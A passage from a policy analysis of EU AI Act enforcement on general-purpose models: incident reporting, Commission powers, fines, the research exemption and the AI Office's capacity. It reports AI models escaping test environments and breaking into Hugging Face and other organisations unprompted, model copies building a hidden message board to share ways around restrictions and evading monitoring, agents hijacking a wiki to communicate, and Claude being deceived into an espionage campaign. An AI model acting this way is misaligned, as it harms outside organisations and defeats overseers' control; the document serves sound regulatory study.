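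Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which is a large enough contribution under any interpretation. The kind of harm is harder to establish, but the successful intrusions look like serious cybersecurity breaches, which would put them under the Code's five-day deadline. The words "cybersecurity breach" fit a break-in at a customer or an unrelated third party just as well as an attack on the model itself, such as the theft of its parameters, though a provider might object that the category is meant for attacks on the model.

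Without the Code, the answer depends on what the attackers took. Stealing personal data about people in the EU could breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If they took only a chemical manufacturer's trade secrets, an authority would have to treat the loss as serious harm to property, and a court might disagree. Anthropic hasn't named the victims, so outsiders can't apply either test to the actual attack.

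Most of the roughly 30 targets seem to have had no confirmed intrusion. The Code uses the term "near miss" for an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. The deadlines in the table apply to actual harm, so a provider that stopped an attack before it caused harm wouldn't have to meet them.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation after detecting it. If it knew from the start that Claude had taken part in a serious breach, its first report would have been due halfway through that work. The Code lets providers add missing information later.

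### How directly the model must have contributed

The words "directly or indirectly" set no minimum for how much a model must contribute to the harm. Under the Code, a provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait until it has proof. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, likewise describes reasonable suspicion as sufficient in its example of damage to critical infrastructure.

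Read literally, the definition could cover a chatbot that corrected the spelling in a phishing email, if the email led to a break-in that shut down a power station. Reporting every such case would overwhelm the AI Office with incidents in which the model hardly mattered. But a provider that reported only attacks that would have been impossible without its model would report almost nothing, because it is so hard to establish how much a model helped the attacker in a real case.

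A sensible middle course would be to report an attack if the model carried out or substantially helped with a step the attack needed. Claude's work in the espionage campaign would clearly qualify. The cryptocurrency mining scheme Talos studied might not, because the recovered conversations don't connect AI directly with the tools behind it. But neither the Act nor the Code contains this test, and two careful providers could reach different answers about the same attack.

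Fraud is harder to fit into the definition than a break-in. Losing one's savings may well count as serious harm to property, but a provider usually sees the conversation but not the payment, so it may never learn that anyone lost money. It is also unclear how to treat many small losses, as with the manipulation ban.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

The Act's enforcement is shared between member states and the Commission, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls a hybrid model. For general-purpose models, the Commission has exclusive powers and uses the AI Office to carry out the work, as the law firm Freshfields explains. It can:

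1. **Request information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and answers from a provider.
2. **Evaluate the model.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model if the provider's answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model.
3. **Require measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".
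4. **Restrict or withdraw the model.** The same article lets the Commission limit the model's supply in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
5. **Impose a fine.** Article 101 sets the limit at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's official online text of *Article 93* uses the word "request" for the third and fourth powers, but a provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. The Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and EU representatives, without evaluating the model first, but the provision doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission would therefore normally have to complete an evaluation before ordering better safeguards against hackers, and attackers could keep using the model in the meantime. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model without an evaluation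 if the step is necessary and appropriate.

The AI Office can also start a structured dialogue before the Commission requires any action. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. For example, a provider might agree to verify the identity of everyone who uses its most powerful hacking functions. A binding commitment could protect people sooner than a long dispute over a fine.

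### When a fine is possible

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model only if the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules on such models, gave a false or incomplete answer to a request for information, refused to take required measures, or withheld access for an evaluation. A provider can therefore be fined for a misleading answer even if its safeguards were good.

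For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million. Both limits are lower than those for prohibited practices, which are 7% or €35 million.

A successful attack doesn't in itself prove that the provider broke Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks, not to prevent every crime. A provider that tested its model properly, watched for suspicious accounts and closed them promptly would have a good defence even if a determined group had deceived the model. Its defence would be much weaker if its own tests had shown that the safeguards were easy to defeat and it had released the model anyway.

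When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code. It must first show the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks paying more.

### The break-ins during tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents had carried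 out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment with limited internet access. According to OpenAI, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the models used a lot of computing power to find a way onto the open internet, then attacked Hugging Face to help them complete the test. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

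The models attacked the organisations without being told to, so these incidents were not misuse. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A better test environment might have prevented the break-ins, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a model to attack someone.

The incidents are still relevant to the duties on misuse because a model that can break out of a test and into a real company could do similar damage for a criminal. The provider therefore has to evaluate and control the same ability in both cases. The definition of a serious incident is also the same, so how the Commission applies it here will influence what providers report when criminals are involved.

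The Hugging Face case also raises doubts about monitoring. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis for the think tank cep, draws on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees. Several copies of the model had turned an internal software tool into a shared message board, where they exchanged ways of getting around the restrictions. OpenAI closed it down, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring missed all this, and the company learned of it about two months later, through an unrelated outage. A company that overlooks its own agents may also overlook an attacker among millions of accounts, although monitoring a test isn't the same as monitoring customers.

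### The report on the German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring of 2026, making about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission said it had received OpenAI's incident report, and describes the report as the first since enforcement began.

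The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay. It is also unclear which part of the definition OpenAI reported the incident under. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applied.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. That standard would be useful in misuse cases, where a provider could otherwise report that it had banned an account without explaining why the attacker could use it for weeks.

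### From first requests to possible proceedings

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then, but now saw that it expected companies to have their documents ready. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission didn't name the companies.

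Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the test incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. On the same day Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Providers rely on such monitoring to catch criminals, so the answers could be useful beyond the two companies' tests.

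Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked for more details in November, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not publicly opened formal proceedings or fined either company.

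### The dispute over the research exemption

The Commission may not have the legal power to punish what happened in these tests. Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a much stronger case under Article 2(8), because they test models that they hope to sell and would struggle to show that their sole purpose was scientific.

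Küsters argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting duty. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, which is the situation Article 2(8) describes. Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market. Lawyers raised similar doubts in October about whether the Act covers testing at all.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, objects that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. This is the simplest argument for applying the Act, but OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released. The Commission would have to establish what each model did.

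The Commission can also rely on the wording of Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But applying this reading to every unreleased model would leave Article 2(8) with little effect. A narrower reading would avoid the conflict by requiring that, once a provider releases a model, its risk assessment must also have covered what could go wrong during that model's development.

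A third argument concerns internal use. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system inside its own business, or once people in the EU use the system's output. In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission (2024) said that a model used purely for internal processes can avoid being treated as placed on the market, but only if it has no systemic risk and doesn't affect people's rights. The most powerful models can't meet these conditions. The argument works well for an unreleased model that staff use every day to write software, but less well for a model in a test, which isn't yet doing the job its developer intended.

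Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but a court would probably not put OpenAI's test in that category just because it accidentally escaped and reached Hugging Face. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its test inside one.

Under the current wording, the case for the exemption is strongest when a new model escapes during its first tests, and weakest when a released model took part. Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report accidents that happen before a model's release, and cites aviation, where independent investigators examine crashes of test flights as well as passenger flights.

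The dispute has little effect on misuse because criminals generally use models that companies have already released. A provider can't invoke the research exemption for a released model when a customer uses it to attack a hospital. The exemption would matter if a thief stole an unreleased model and used it for attacks. The provider could argue that its security duty hadn't yet begun, even though the damage would be the same as with a released model.

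### Whether the AI Office can detect failures

The AI Office can learn of problems without relying on the provider. The Act's scientific panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk. Companies that build products on a model can complain if they think its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

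Whistleblowers may be the most valuable of these sources on misuse. An employee could know that a company had ignored warnings about criminal accounts, while a firm that builds on the model sees only its own traffic. But these channels inform the Office only when someone outside it has noticed a failure and is willing to report it.

Staffing is a more basic concern. In a 2025 statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff. That was a target, not a count of current staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulating agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. They also warn that dividing enforcement between the Office and national authorities could delay action. For instance, if an agent runs scams, the Office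 may supervise the model while a national authority supervises the product.

The Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

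Repeating a provider's capability tests would not be enough to check its work on misuse. The Office would also need to know how many attackers the provider had caught, how long they had been active and how many it had missed. Providers can supply the first two figures from their records, but nobody has a complete count of missed attackers.

The Office could inexpensively check incident reports against attacks that others have published. If a security company found evidence that criminals had used a model to rob several businesses, and the provider had reported nothing, the Office could ask when the provider learned of the attacks and what it did next. This wouldn't reveal unpublished attacks, but it would make it riskier for a provider to stay silent about those that others publish.

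A provider that hosts its model has records of how customers use it, and the Office can request them, but it needs the provider's cooperation to test the model with its safeguards removed. With an open-weight model, the Office can download a copy and run such tests itself, but it can't get a record of the attacks from the provider.
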